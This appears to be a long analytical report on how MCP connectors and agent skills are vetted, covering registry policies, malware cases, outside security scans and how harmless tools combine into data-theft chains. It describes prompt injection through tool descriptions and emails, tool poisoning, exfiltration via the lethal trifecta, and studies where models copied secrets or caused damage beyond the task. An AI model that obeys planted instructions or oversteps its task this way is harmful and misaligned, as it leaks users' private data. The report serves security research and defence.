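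Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A programmer who starts a fresh virtual machine every morning may install the same connector every day, while someone who adds a ready-made connector inside a chat app never appears in the download records. Remote connectors, which made up about half of the official registry in Afsar's August count, need no download. Stein compared downloads with Smithery's own count of uses in early and mid-2025 and found that IT tools made up about 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads. Download figures therefore seem to overstate programmers' share of use somewhat.

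The few figures on actual calls point to very fast growth. In August 2026, ChatGPT users' MCP calls reached 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The foundation didn't publish the January number, and around that time OpenAI was extending ChatGPT's MCP support to tools that take actions, so some of the increase came from people getting a new feature. Resend, a company that sends email for other businesses, passed a million calls in a month. *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reported in November that calls at Neon, a database company, had grown about 14% a week since August, a rate at which they double in a little over five weeks.

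None of these figures distinguishes between calls that read data and calls that change something, so the share of real use that consists of actions is still unknown. Much of that use may also be out of public view. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, found that companies use connectors they built for themselves more than public ones. Those connectors can reach payroll systems and customer records, and no public registry lists them.

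## What it means to vet a connector, and who does it

A public list may show a checkmark beside one email connector and a warning beside another. Vetting a connector can mean confirming who published it, scanning its files for malware, reading its code, sending test requests to the running program or watching a model use it. Each check finds different faults, so a connector can pass one and fail the rest.

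### Five kinds of check

An identity check confirms that whoever lists a connector under a company's name controls that company's web domain or account. It stops impostors and lets a market identify whom to ban if something goes wrong. Unknown developers can pass it by publishing under their own names, however bad their code is.

A malware scan compares a connector's files with known malicious programs and looks for suspicious patterns, such as code that collects saved passwords. Scans are practical to run on every upload, but they work poorly when the harmful act resembles the connector's normal job. One example is `postmark-mcp`, an email package whose backdoor came to light in September 2025. CloudSEK, a security company, calls it the first confirmed malicious connector in real use. Its code added a hidden recipient to the emails it sent, which does not look like malware because an email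 tool is supposed to send email. Automated scans that check tool descriptions for injected instructions would probably have missed it too, because the harmful part was in the code.

Someone reading that code could have spotted the extra address. Code review also finds honest mistakes, such as a connector that passes whatever the model writes straight to a database. But code review is slow and requires the source code, which the operator of a remote connector doesn't have to publish. Even when the code is public, a reviewer can't be sure that the operator's computers run the same version.

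Live probing means sending requests to a running connector and examining the responses. It doesn't require the source code, and it can reveal that a connector returns data without requiring a login or mishandles unexpected input. Testers find only the faults they test for, and on other people's systems they have to limit their tests to avoid doing damage. They also can't see what an operator does with data once the connector receives it.

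The last kind of check is to give a model some tasks and watch how it uses the tool. This can show, for example, that a vague tool description leads the model to email the wrong person, a fault that isn't in the code. The result depends on the model, the host application and the other tools in the session, all of which may be different for a user.

All five checks apply only to the connector as it was on the day it was checked. The operator of a remote connector can replace its code an hour later, and users will get the new version without installing anything.

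### Authors, package registries and the official registry

A connector's authors know its code best, but the protocol doesn't require them to check it. Anthropic and OpenAI both require authors to try out a connector before submitting it to their directories, but this mainly shows that the connector works. Many authors also stop maintaining what they publish. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* classified more than half of 8,401 connector projects as low-value or abandoned, so there may be nobody left to fix flaws in many of them.

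Local connectors usually reach users through package registries such as NPM, PyPI and Docker Hub, which host the code. The official MCP registry hosts no code, and each of its entries holds a name, a description and a pointer to a package or a web address. The maintainers of MCP called all of this "self-reported information" when they launched the registry. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes it as raw material for other markets.

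The official registry checks names. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* explains that an author writes the connector's registry name into the package, logs in with GitHub or proves control of a web domain, then publishes with a single command. Nobody else can list a connector under that account's name.

Model Context Protocol leaves security scanning of the connectors in its registry to package registries, such as NPM and PyPI, and to the marketplaces that copy its list. Remote connectors, which make up about half of the list, may have no package for NPM or PyPI to scan. When they have none, only the marketplaces are left to check them.

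The registry's moderators remove malware, spam, illegal content and connectors that don't work, but not connectors with security vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol's moderation policy says users should "assume minimal-to-no moderation". When moderators remove an entry, they mark it as deleted, but its details stay available, and any market that copied the entry has to check for the new status and drop its copy. *MCP Registry Aggregators* recommends that markets keep this status up to date, and describes the moderation policy as "permissive".

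The maintainers say they never meant people to install connectors straight from this list. They expect host applications to use a market that adds its own ratings, scans or curation. That division of labour is sensible if the markets vet the connectors they list. OX Security, which sells protection for software supply chains, tried submitting a malicious connector to 11 markets. Nine accepted it without review, and OX reports that only GitHub's blocked it.

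### The curated directories

Anthropic's directory labels connectors "Community" or "Verified". Every submission gets an automatic scan for compliance with the company's policy and appears as "Community" by default. Anthropic may then select connectors that seem highly useful to Claude users for the "Verified" label, and it tells authors that reviewers test each tool only in those connectors. Users can also add any connector by its web address as a "Custom" one, which Anthropic doesn't review at all.

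Anthropic now claims less for its Verified checkmark than it once did. In an earlier version of *Connector verification*, the company told users that it had reviewed Verified connectors "for quality and security". On the current page, it says it tests them for quality and compatibility, and that verification "isn't a security audit". The newer wording fits the described procedure better, because a functional test shows that `send_email` sends an email but may not show whether the email also goes to other recipients.

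Anthropic's rules still exclude some bad designs. A connector must put reading data and changing data in separate tools and label each tool accordingly. Its descriptions must not contain hidden instructions or tell Claude to use other software that the user didn't ask for. Under the Anthropic directory policy, connectors that transfer money need Anthropic's written agreement. Anthropic told developers that missing labels were the most common reason for delay or rejection, accounting for 30% of rejections. Most tools in Afsar's random sample from the official registry had no labels, so the labeling rule probably makes a real difference to what a host application can warn about.

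Anthropic's directory has looser identity requirements than the official registry. Its policy requires authors to own or control the services their connectors link to, but Anthropic doesn't ask for the technical proof of domain ownership that the registry requires.

OpenAI asks for more. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* requires the publisher to verify a personal or business identity and prove control of the connector's web domain by placing a code on it. Automated scans then examine the tools. The publisher also gives the review team a test account, a video and eight test cases. Five cases are requests the connector should carry out, and three are requests it should not, such as asking a note-taking connector to transfer $100. Under its *Plugins* guidelines, OpenAI also rejects tools whose descriptions try to steer the model away from competitors.

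The negative cases are a good idea because ordinary functional tests rarely check which requests a tool rejects. But the connector's author writes all eight cases, and a dishonest author will choose ones that the connector passes. The required materials don't include the source code of a remote connector.

OpenAI is stricter about later changes too. It rescans published connectors every day, holds back changes that the scan flags, and keeps new tools unavailable until they are approved. This should catch a connector that adds a tool for deleting files. But if an operator changes only the code behind a tool, a scan of the tool's definition won't detect the change.

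By contrast, Microsoft (2025) announced in May that connectors in its Windows registry would need signed code, tool definitions that stay fixed while the connector runs, and security tests of their interfaces. A signature identifies the publisher and lets Microsoft revoke the connector. The preview policy it described in November required signed packages that declare what they need and can run in a contained environment, though developers could switch these checks off for testing. The policy covers only connectors that go through the registry, and the security company Origin pointed out that connectors can run on Windows without doing so.

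GitHub launched its own registry that September with a "curated selection" of connectors (GitHub, 2025), which may explain why OX's malicious upload failed there. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, ties every connector it builds for its catalogue to one exact version of the source code, so it can show users which code they are running (Docker, 2025). A directory listing for a remote connector can't guarantee this.

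### Host applications and employers

A host application receives the tool descriptions before the model does, so it is well placed to check them for injected instructions. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven hosts against four kinds of attack hidden in tool descriptions. Five did not check the descriptions before passing them to the model, and the MCP specification doesn't require hosts to.

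Six of the hosts ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their outcomes differed, so the host application matters. The experiment hardly varied the model, so it can't support Huang and colleagues' further conclusion that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model.

A host that doesn't check tool descriptions relies on the model to detect problems in them. Huang and colleagues cite MCPTox, a benchmark that tried 1,312 malicious test cases on 20 models, using 353 real tools from 45 running connectors. OpenAI's o1-mini followed the planted instructions in 72.8% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Both models are now old. A model can ignore a planted instruction without refusing it, so the low refusal rates don't mean that nearly all the attacks worked. Still, *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises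 a reply to OX Security in which Anthropic treats detection by the model as a best effort and not as a security boundary.

Employers can add their own check. On Anthropic's plans for organisations, an owner has to add a connector before other members can log in to it, and on the Team plan members can send the owner a request. The owner may read the code or approve every request within seconds. A careful employer has an advantage over any directory because it knows what the connector will have access to. This matters since a flaw that is tolerable in a connector for the canteen menu may be unacceptable in one for payroll.

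The table below leaves out employers because each sets its own rules. A dash means that the party's published rules don't mention that check or, for host applications, that Huang and colleagues didn't test for it.

| Party | Publisher's identity | Automated scan | Code review | Live test | Trial with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package registries | Account login | Malware and known flaws | — | — | — |
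| Official MCP registry | GitHub account or web domain | Left to others | — | — | — |
| Anthropic, Community | Contact details | Directory policy | — | — | By the author |
| Anthropic, Verified | Contact details | Directory policy | — | Every tool | By the author |
| OpenAI | Legal identity and web domain | Tool definitions, daily | — | With a test account | Eight cases from the author |
| Windows registry (2025 plans) | Signed code | — | — | Security test of interfaces | — |
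| Host applications | — | Tool descriptions, in two of seven hosts | — | — | — |

The empty code review column matters most to a user deciding whom to trust. None of these parties promises that a person has read a connector's code before the connector appears, though individual reviewers may well read code when something looks odd.

### What outside tests have found

Outside researchers have done some of the missing vetting, usually by running automated tools on thousands of connectors. Their main figures vary widely, mostly because the researchers count different things.

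In 2025 Hasan and colleagues analysed the code of 1,899 open-source connectors. Huang and colleagues report that the analysis found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them and signs of tool poisoning, meaning malicious instructions in a tool's description, in 5.5%. Reading code can cover many connectors that nobody could safely probe, but it can't show what a running connector enforces. A login check may sit in front of the connector, or the operator may have switched that check off.

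The best evidence on how far to trust such scans comes from *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro. They used an AI agent to search the code of about 19,000 connectors, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. They then asked the same model to remove its own hallucinations, which still left more than 15,000. They drew 2,287 of these at random, and a different model kept 438. People examined all 438 by hand and confirmed 93.

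About four in five of the final alarms were false, and only 4% of the sampled reports proved valid. In many of the false alarms, the agent had ignored context. For example, it warned that an attacker could change a database through a connector that already allowed its users to change it. Oliveira and Fiser had told the agent not to report missing logins, but it still reported them in 17% of cases.

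From these figures they estimate that between 600 and 1,650 of the connectors have exploitable flaws, with a best guess of about 770. But they multiplied the number of connectors by 4%, which is a share of reported vulnerabilities. Applying the 4% to the 15,000 reports gives about 610 vulnerabilities, and fewer than 610 affected connectors, because some had more than one flaw. The 93 confirmed flaws, for example, came from 68 connectors. The estimate could also be too low, because nobody examined the 1,849 reports that the second model rejected, and nobody knows how many flaws the first search missed.

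Oliveira and Fiser found signs of AI-written code in 42.6% of the flawed connectors and estimate that at least 20% of all connectors contain such code. AI-written connectors may be more likely to be flawed, but the 20% is a deliberately cautious estimate, so the true difference could be much smaller.

Padilla, whose *Exposed by Design* provided the count of active remote connectors, tested 414 of them live in July 2026. Padilla's test software looked for injected text in tool descriptions, sent harmless versions of common attacks and compared the answers with normal ones. It also listed each connector's tools twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after a call, to see whether they changed. Padilla checked the strongest findings by hand, confirmed 68 vulnerabilities and reported them to the connectors' authors. One document-search connector passed its search text to a database unchecked,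 so a crafted search returned far more than it should have.

The figure that drew the most attention, that 91.8% of the tested connectors lacked OAuth, overstates the problem. A connector without OAuth may still require a key, and Padilla left out connectors that demanded a login at first contact, which pushes the share up. In the one round where Padilla counted connectors that let anybody call their tools without credentials, there were 106 out of 464, or 23%, which is still a lot.

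Padilla also counted 687 tools that offer to run commands on the connector's computer without requiring a login. This count is based largely on the tools' names and descriptions, and some of the tools may run inside a sandbox. Padilla worked alone and has not yet measured how often each automated test is wrong, so the 68 hand-checked vulnerabilities are the most reliable result. They don't show how common vulnerabilities are among connectors in general, and the study leaves out local connectors.

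Many connectors also disappeared within days, a problem that better tests would not solve. Of the 464 that answered on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Some were probably experiments on a developer's laptop. When a connector disappears, it is hard to report a flaw to anyone, and the same code can return at a new address.

OX Security's September 2026 study covered 15,465 connectors from the official registry, GitHub's registry and the marketplace of the coding assistant Cline, and looked mainly at where they lead. Muncaster reported that nearly 16% of 5,095 host names pointed to computers outside the United States, including in Russia and China. That matters to a company that must keep its data in one country, but it is not a flaw in the connector. More worryingly, over 2% of the names, or more than 100, no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. Whoever buys one can impersonate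 the old connector, and could probably also pass a domain check because they would own the domain.

A scan by BlueRock Security, cited by CloudSEK, found a far higher rate than any of these, with 36.7% of more than 7,000 connectors vulnerable to a single type of flaw, in which a connector can be tricked into fetching data from a private network. Trend Micro calculated its low rate after people had rejected most of the alarms, so it doesn't really conflict with BlueRock's. *Same Name, Different Server*, which reports a larger census, calls the weaknesses it found "mundane". They are mostly old programming mistakes, repeated in new software, that developers already know how to fix.

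### Flaws from well-known publishers

Many users would reasonably prefer a connector from Google to one from a stranger, because it is safer against deliberate theft. But the same type of flaw that BlueRock counted has turned up in connectors from Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that all five have fixed it.

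The flaw arises when a connector accepts a web address from the model and fetches it without checking where it leads. Someone who can influence the model, for instance by hiding an instruction in an email, can then make the connector contact systems inside the publisher's or user's network that outsiders can't reach. In its advisory, Google rated the severity of its own case 8.0 out of 10.

JPMorgan's connector had two tools for fetching documents. One checked the address against a list of allowed sites, and the other fetched any address. The bank had adapted the connector from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the bank's changes introduced the danger. A reviewer who had checked only the Amazon version or only the first tool would have missed it.

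Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who reported all five cases, had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make this mistake. The cases support his prediction, but they can't show how common the mistake is because he went looking for it. He also reported unresolved findings in five connectors run by the US federal government, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

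Connectors from other large publishers have had similar problems. Akamai found vulnerabilities in connectors for the Apache databases Doris and Pinot and for Alibaba's database service. The Pinot vulnerability received the maximum severity score of 10. Anthropic's own connector for the version-control system Git also had flaws.

A well-known publisher is more likely to fix a flaw in its connector. JPMorgan has a team that receives reports from outsiders, and Google published an advisory listing the affected versions. Padilla found that individual authors sometimes fixed a flaw within a day and sometimes didn't answer for weeks, and that some had abandoned code that was still running.

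### Malicious skills

Skills are even easier to publish than connectors, because a skill can contain only written instructions. The clearest case of mass abuse was on ClawHub, the public skill market for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. In early February 2026, the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills there and identified 341 as malicious. Most of the malicious skills came with instructions for the user to first install another program, which stole passwords and other data. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

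OpenClaw responded within days by having VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, check every skill. The market blocks skills that the scan identifies as malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and rescans all of them daily. Scanning is well suited to the attack that Koi found, in which a skill's instructions led to a known password-stealing program. It is less suited to a skill that contains no program and asks the model to include a customer list in its next email. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged that a carefully worded prompt injection could get through.

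Skills are hard to scan because the warning signs are also normal features. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *claude-verifier* (2026) audit, an automated review in another skill market, gave a skill a "Pass" and a risk level of "SAFE" while flagging that it downloads software, runs commands and asks for a secret key. The audit's reasons for passing it are sensible, since the software comes from the official NPM library and the key goes only to the service the user chooses. But many of the malicious skills on ClawHub also asked for a download and a command, and the downloaded program made them dangerous.

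## Why tools that are harmless alone can do harm together

Someone vetting a file connector might check that it stays inside the folder the user chose. Someone vetting an email connector might check that it sends each message only to the recipients the model named. `postmark-mcp` would have failed that check because it added a hidden recipient. Suppose both connectors pass and a user installs them. She doesn't want her tax return to reach a stranger, but neither check covers that. The model can read the return through the file connector and attach it to an email through the email connector, while both work as advertised.

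Each tool in a combination can meet its own safety condition while the combination violates a condition that applies to the tools together. This can happen even if no tool has a bug and no developer is malicious. Passing every separate check therefore doesn't rule out harm, though how often combinations cause harm is a separate question.

### A proof with three elements

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the smallest formal version of this problem. It models a system as a set of things an agent has or can reach, plus rules for which combinations of them make another one reachable. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything the agent can reach from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome.

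Let r stand for reading private files, s for sending email, and f for a private file in a stranger's inbox. Only f is forbidden, and the only rule is that r and s together make f reachable. Then:

- cl({r}) = {r}, which is safe.
- cl({s}) = {s}, which is safe.
- cl({r, s}) = {r, s, f}, which is unsafe.

This result depends on a rule with two conditions. If every rule had a single condition, anything reachable from two sets together would already be reachable from one of them, so joining safe sets would always be safe. But rules with several conditions are common in ordinary work. Spera found a step that needed several things at once in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. Those runs were everyday tasks, so the figure doesn't measure harm. Spera acknowledges that the proof is deliberately simple and that logicians and security researchers knew of the effect long before AI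 agents.

Spera's conclusion that better component design cannot fix the problem goes too far. An email tool that can write only to its own user can't send a file to a stranger, whatever file connector the user adds later. Checking each tool separately can therefore protect the whole system if the conditions each tool must meet are strict enough. But such a tool can't write to the dentist's clinic either, and people install email connectors to write to others.

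Spera's model also leaves out the order of calls. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of a database query tool and a tool for managing projects on GitHub. Each is acceptable alone, but using the database tool and then the GitHub tool can send database records to an outside service. In Spera's model, adding a tool can also never make a set safer, though in practice a tool that saves a backup before every edit might.

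*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of permissions. Even if every call is authorized, the sequence can give the agent more access than any one policy was meant to allow.

### Why the code does not show the link

In ordinary software, functions call each other by name, so an analysis program can trace the calls and work out where data might flow. Tools do not call each other. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a connector with one tool for writing files and another for running commands. The second tool blocks a list of dangerous commands, but it does not check the contents of any file that a command runs. A model or a user can therefore write a blocked command into a file with the first tool and run that file with the second. An analysis program finds no connection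 between the two tools, even with their complete source code, because the connection arises only when someone or a model runs one after the other.

Data can pass between tools through files, databases, browser state or the conversation, as the clinic's address did in the dentist example.

A careful reviewer who sees both tools could guess how they might do harm together. A reviewer can realistically see both when one person wrote them, but when two strangers did, the reviewer of one tool doesn't know what else a user will install.

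Engineers have long known of a similar problem, which they call feature interaction. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents and argues that complex systems often fail when features that are safe on their own conflict at run time, even though no part is faulty. The engineers of a conventional product at least know which features they shipped together, but with open connectors the user chooses the features and the model chooses a new sequence of them for each request.

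### The confused deputy

The best-known early version of this problem in computer security appears in *The Confused Deputy*, where Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output.

*Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture notes from UT Austin, explains that the compiler also recorded each customer's use in a billing file. Customers weren't allowed to change that file but the compiler was, so a customer who named it as the place for debugging output could make the compiler overwrite the bills. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there and correctly found that it was.

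The compiler had authority from both the customer and the administrator, and it used the administrator's authority to carry out the customer's instructions. A model with several connectors is in a similar position. It can use the user's authority over her files and mailbox, and it reads text from people who have no authority over either. If a stranger emails to ask for a file and the model sends it, the model's credentials are valid for both connectors.

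Anyone who read the compiler's code could have predicted what it would do with a given file name, but reading a model's code isn't enough to predict with certainty whether it will obey a given email.

### Willison's three-part test

Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", proposed a simple test for dangerous combinations. As Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, sets it out, an attacker can steal data if an agent has all of the following:

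1. access to private data
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker could control
3. a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

Any two of these are tolerable because the theft requires all three. An agent that can read the user's medical records and a stranger's email may obey an instruction in the email, but it has no way to send the records anywhere. If it can read the records and send messages but never reads anything from outsiders, no outsider can give it the instruction. If it can read strangers' emails and reply but has no private data, an attacker can control it but has nothing to steal. When an agent has all three, an attacker can use a single message to tell it what to fetch and where to send the data.

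"Tolerable" here refers only to the risk of theft. In the first case, the attacker could still have the agent delete the records if one of its tools allows that, and in the third, the agent could still send spam from the user's account.

The test depends on the number of abilities, and one connector can supply several. An email connector often has all three, because an inbox is private, anyone can write to it and the connector can send replies. GitHub's official connector also had all three when Willison wrote, because it could read public comments and private code, and could publish changes. So a user with one connector can fail the test, even though a user with ten connectors for public weather reports passes.

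The third ability is the hardest to recognise. Almost any request to a web address can carry data in the address, so a tool that only reads web pages can also send data out. In July 2026, Willison described a flaw that Ayush Paul had found in Claude's tool for fetching pages (*30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, 2026). Anthropic had restricted which addresses the tool could visit, but the tool could still follow links inside pages it had already fetched. An attacker could use a hostile page to learn the user's name, home city and employer from the links Claude chose. Anthropic has since closed the gap. A read-only label on such a tool would be accurate but would not indicate this danger.

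Willison wrote in 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent that has all three abilities, but that is no longer true of the strongest models. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three recent Claude models working in Anthropic's coding tool, and none succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted that the same protection would stop an agent from installing a malicious package when a project's instructions list it as a routine step. The three abilities make theft possible, and the model and the host's safeguards affect how likely it is.

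### Anthropic's Git and Filesystem connectors

A case from 2025 involved two connectors that Anthropic published as examples for other developers. One was for Git, a version-control system that keeps a project's files in a folder called a repository. The other, Filesystem, let a model read and write files.

The security company Cyata found three flaws in the Git connector and describes them in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*. The connector worked on any repository on the computer, even when a user had limited it to one. It could also turn any folder into a repository and overwrite files that had nothing to do with Git. An attacker who got a model to read a planted instruction could use these flaws to delete files or to load private ones into the model's context. The Git connector could not run the attacker's own commands.

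The Filesystem connector could not run the attacker's commands either, because it could write a script but could not give it permission to run. With both connectors installed, the commands could run, because Git carries out certain commands listed in a repository's settings and the Filesystem connector could write those settings. Text on a web page could therefore cause an attacker's commands to run on the user's computer.

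This case only partly illustrates the composition problem, because the Git connector was faulty on its own. But the worst outcome needed both connectors, and Cyata reported no flaw in the Filesystem one. Many code editors can also write files without any connector, so a list of installed connectors might not have revealed the danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* noted that the flaws affected default installations, whereas earlier MCP flaws had typically needed an unusual set-up.

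Cyata first wrote to Anthropic on 24 June 2025 about the ignored setting and the creation of repositories. Anthropic marked the report as informative the next day and did not accept it as a vulnerability. Cyata sent a second report on 6 July that added the overwriting flaw and showed how the pair could run commands. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September.

Anthropic fixed the flaws in stages. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), a flaw record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, Anthropic removed the tool for creating repositories in version 2025.9.25, whose number suggests a release in late September. The pair depended on that tool. Arghire, in *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure*, reports that version 2025.12.18 resolved all three flaws, nearly six months after the first report. The official record, MITRE's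 *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), listed no known exploitation as of 18 December.

Anthropic reopened the case only after Cyata showed what the two connectors could do together, but the second report also described a new flaw, so the combination may not have been the reason. Zha and colleagues had a similar experience when they reported that three ordinary tools in a popular browser connector, used in sequence, could send a file from the user's computer to an attacker's website. The maintainers considered this outside the project's security scope, but fixed the file handling about two weeks later. It is unclear who is responsible for fixing such a sequence when every tool in it works as its author intended.

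### How many connectors hold the pieces

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, looked for the three abilities in public connectors. They collected 1,360 connectors that a single command could install, containing 12,230 tools. A language model read the tool descriptions and picked out tools that seemed able to take in outside text, read private data or send data out. Three people checked its choices, which left 5,666 candidates. The researchers then had Cursor, an AI code editor, call each candidate, planting fake secrets where they could, to test whether the tool did what its description suggested.

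They confirmed 1,062 tools, found in 370 of the connectors (27%). Of those connectors, 359 had only one of the three abilities, seven had two, and two had all three. (The published breakdown doesn't account for the other two.) By this count, an attacker who wants to steal data nearly always needs the user to have installed several connectors. They found 128 connectors that take in outside text, 155 that read private data and 96 that send data out, which makes about 1.9 million possible combinations that would provide all three abilities.

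The count of two connectors with all three abilities is probably too low. About 30% of the connectors needed accounts that the researchers could not easily get, and others needed software that was costly to set up. Only three of the 54 connectors for email and other communication counted as sources of outside text, although anyone can write to an inbox. Even if the true number were ten times higher, most of the 370 connectors would lack at least one of the three abilities.

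Zhao and colleagues built ten tool chains from popular connectors to test whether the pieces worked together. Nine chains combined tools from different connectors, and one used only tools from a Microsoft 365 connector. Each attack began when the model, handling an ordinary request, read a page or email that contained a planted instruction. The editor ran every tool call without asking the user. The researchers tried each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded, with zero to eight successes per chain. The chain that never succeeded required the model to publish private work plans as the name of a music collection. The researchers concluded that attacks succeed more often when the tools have some natural relation to each other.

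The choice of model mattered even more. The researchers tested one chain of three common connectors with seven model settings in up to five host applications. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while 53 of 75 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models are now old. As in the newer tests of Claude, a dangerous set of tools may do no harm with one model and leak data with another, and a connector's author can't know which model will use it.

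### Tool chains inside one connector

Zha and colleagues, who built a program called SCAN-MCP, made the larger measurement and updated their results in November 2026. They collected 10,121 connectors with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025, so the data come from early in MCP's growth.

SCAN-MCP first finds the code behind each tool. A language model then summarises what the tool takes in and what it can affect, such as files, commands or network requests. For every ordered pair of tools in a connector, the model judges whether the first could produce something the second uses or make the second possible. Fixed rules then keep only chains of at most four tools that start with input an attacker could control and end in a potentially harmful action. For each remaining chain, the model proposes a sequence of calls and the effect they should have.

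This produced 27,123 unconfirmed reports, 8,422 about tool chains and the rest about single tools. Some repeat each other. When the researchers grouped similar reports, those about chains fell into 6,848 groups.

To check the reports, the researchers drew 100 connectors at random, in proportion to their sources and programming languages, and tested every report on them in an isolated virtual machine. They confirmed 19 of 20 chain reports and 105 of 130 single-tool reports. They also ran the last tool of each confirmed chain by itself, from the same starting state and with the same privileges, and none of the 19 produced the harmful effect. This is the best direct evidence that tools that are harmless alone can do harm together, because it shows that the earlier tools were necessary and that the last one was not simply broken.

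However, the sample is small, and its 19 confirmed chains came from only nine connectors. Connectors with 50 or more tools accounted for 31% of the chain reports in the full collection but none of those in the sample. The sample therefore does not show that 95% of the 8,422 reports are correct. SCAN-MCP also misses chains. When the researchers turned off some of its filters, it reported many more false alarms but also eight more chains that they could confirm.

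The researchers assume an attacker who can call the tools through ordinary prompts or requests. A confirmed chain of calls therefore shows that those calls have the harmful effect when made in sequence, but not that a planted email would get a current model to make them.

SCAN-MCP looked only for chains within a single connector, where one project had published all the tools and could in principle have tested them together. Zha and colleagues left chains across connectors for later work because data can pass between connectors in many ways that are hard to trace and reproduce. The 8,422 reports therefore include no cases like the Git and Filesystem one.

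The two studies' results differ because they count different kinds of attack. Zhao and colleagues found hardly any connectors that could support a whole attack, but they counted only the three abilities needed to steal data through prompt injection. Zha and colleagues found thousands of possible chains inside single connectors, but SCAN-MCP also counts chains that run forbidden commands or change files, and many of those chains need just two tools. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that most data-theft chains need several connectors, but not that most harmful chains do.

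### Harm without an attacker

In all the cases so far, somebody intended the harm. A model can also cause harm by mistake or by doing more than the user asked. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) separates an agent's own failures, such as misreading a goal, from errors by the person who set it up, such as giving it too broad a task, and from harm caused by an outsider's planted instruction. Willison also distinguishes accidents from attacks and worries more about attacks.

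*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) distinguishes an agent's plain mistakes, in which it understands the user but clicks the wrong button, from "unintended behavior", in which it acts purposefully towards a harmful result that the user never wanted. The result may be the same for the user, but clicking more accurately would prevent only the plain mistakes.

Willison's test does not cover either kind. A thief needs an agent with all three abilities, but a careless agent can leak data with only two: reading private data and putting it somewhere else. A combination of tools with no untrusted content passes the test but can still expose a password.

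*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers gave five models 147 office and programming tasks and eight trusted connectors, including ones for files, databases and a web browser. They planted fake passwords and keys in the material, but no instructions, and checked whether the models copied these secrets elsewhere. Some tasks required copying them, such as an order to copy everything in a folder. Others asked only for a report, summary or script, which the model could have written without the secrets.

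In the second group, the models copied secrets in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate and MiniMax-M2.7 the highest, although MiniMax also completed the most tasks. The route the data took mattered more than the model. When GPT-5.4 saved material from a web page, it copied secrets it didn't need in two thirds of the runs, but it never did so when copying from file to file. Li and colleagues suggest the reason is that a web page arrives as one block of text, whereas a database query can leave out the column with the passwords. Detailed instructions about what to leave out reduced the copying nearly to zero for GPT-5.4, but reduced it much less for two other models.

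These rates measure exposure rather than harm. A key copied into a local report does no harm until someone shares the report, and the researchers did not test email or cloud storage, where a copied key could more easily reach an outsider. They wrote all the tasks themselves and ran each one once per model and set of data. Some of the routes stay within one connector. The rates may also understate exposure, because the method detected only exact copies and missed secrets that a model had reworded or encoded.

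There is much less evidence of accidental harm from combining tools than of attacks. MCPHunt shows that this accidental harm happens under controlled conditions, but Li and colleagues have not yet checked their results against records of real company use. The deleted database and the unwanted purchase that Stix and colleagues describe are real cases of overreach, but neither clearly depended on combining tools, since one tool with too much access would have been enough.

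Few reports of accidents would be weak evidence that accidents are rare, because users may not notice the damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which a coding agent completes the task but also does damage, for example by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. An attack may eventually be discovered when somebody uses the stolen data, but a user who has received the report she asked for has little reason to check whether it contains a password.

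## Whether combinations can be tested before use

Users may never notice such a leak, so it would help if someone had already tested the same connectors together. Whether anyone could do that depends first on how many combinations there are. The official registry listed 21,643 connectors in August 2026, according to *Same Name, Different Server*, a census by Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University. That many connectors can form 234,198,903 pairs, about 1.69 trillion triples, and a number of sets of ten that is about 6 followed by 36 zeros.

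A tester can cover many pairs at once by installing several connectors in one session. Ten connectors contain 45 pairs, so covering all 234,198,903 pairs once takes at least about 5.2 million runs. At ten minutes per run, a thousand computers would finish in about five weeks. A large company could afford that, so the number of pairs alone doesn't rule out testing.

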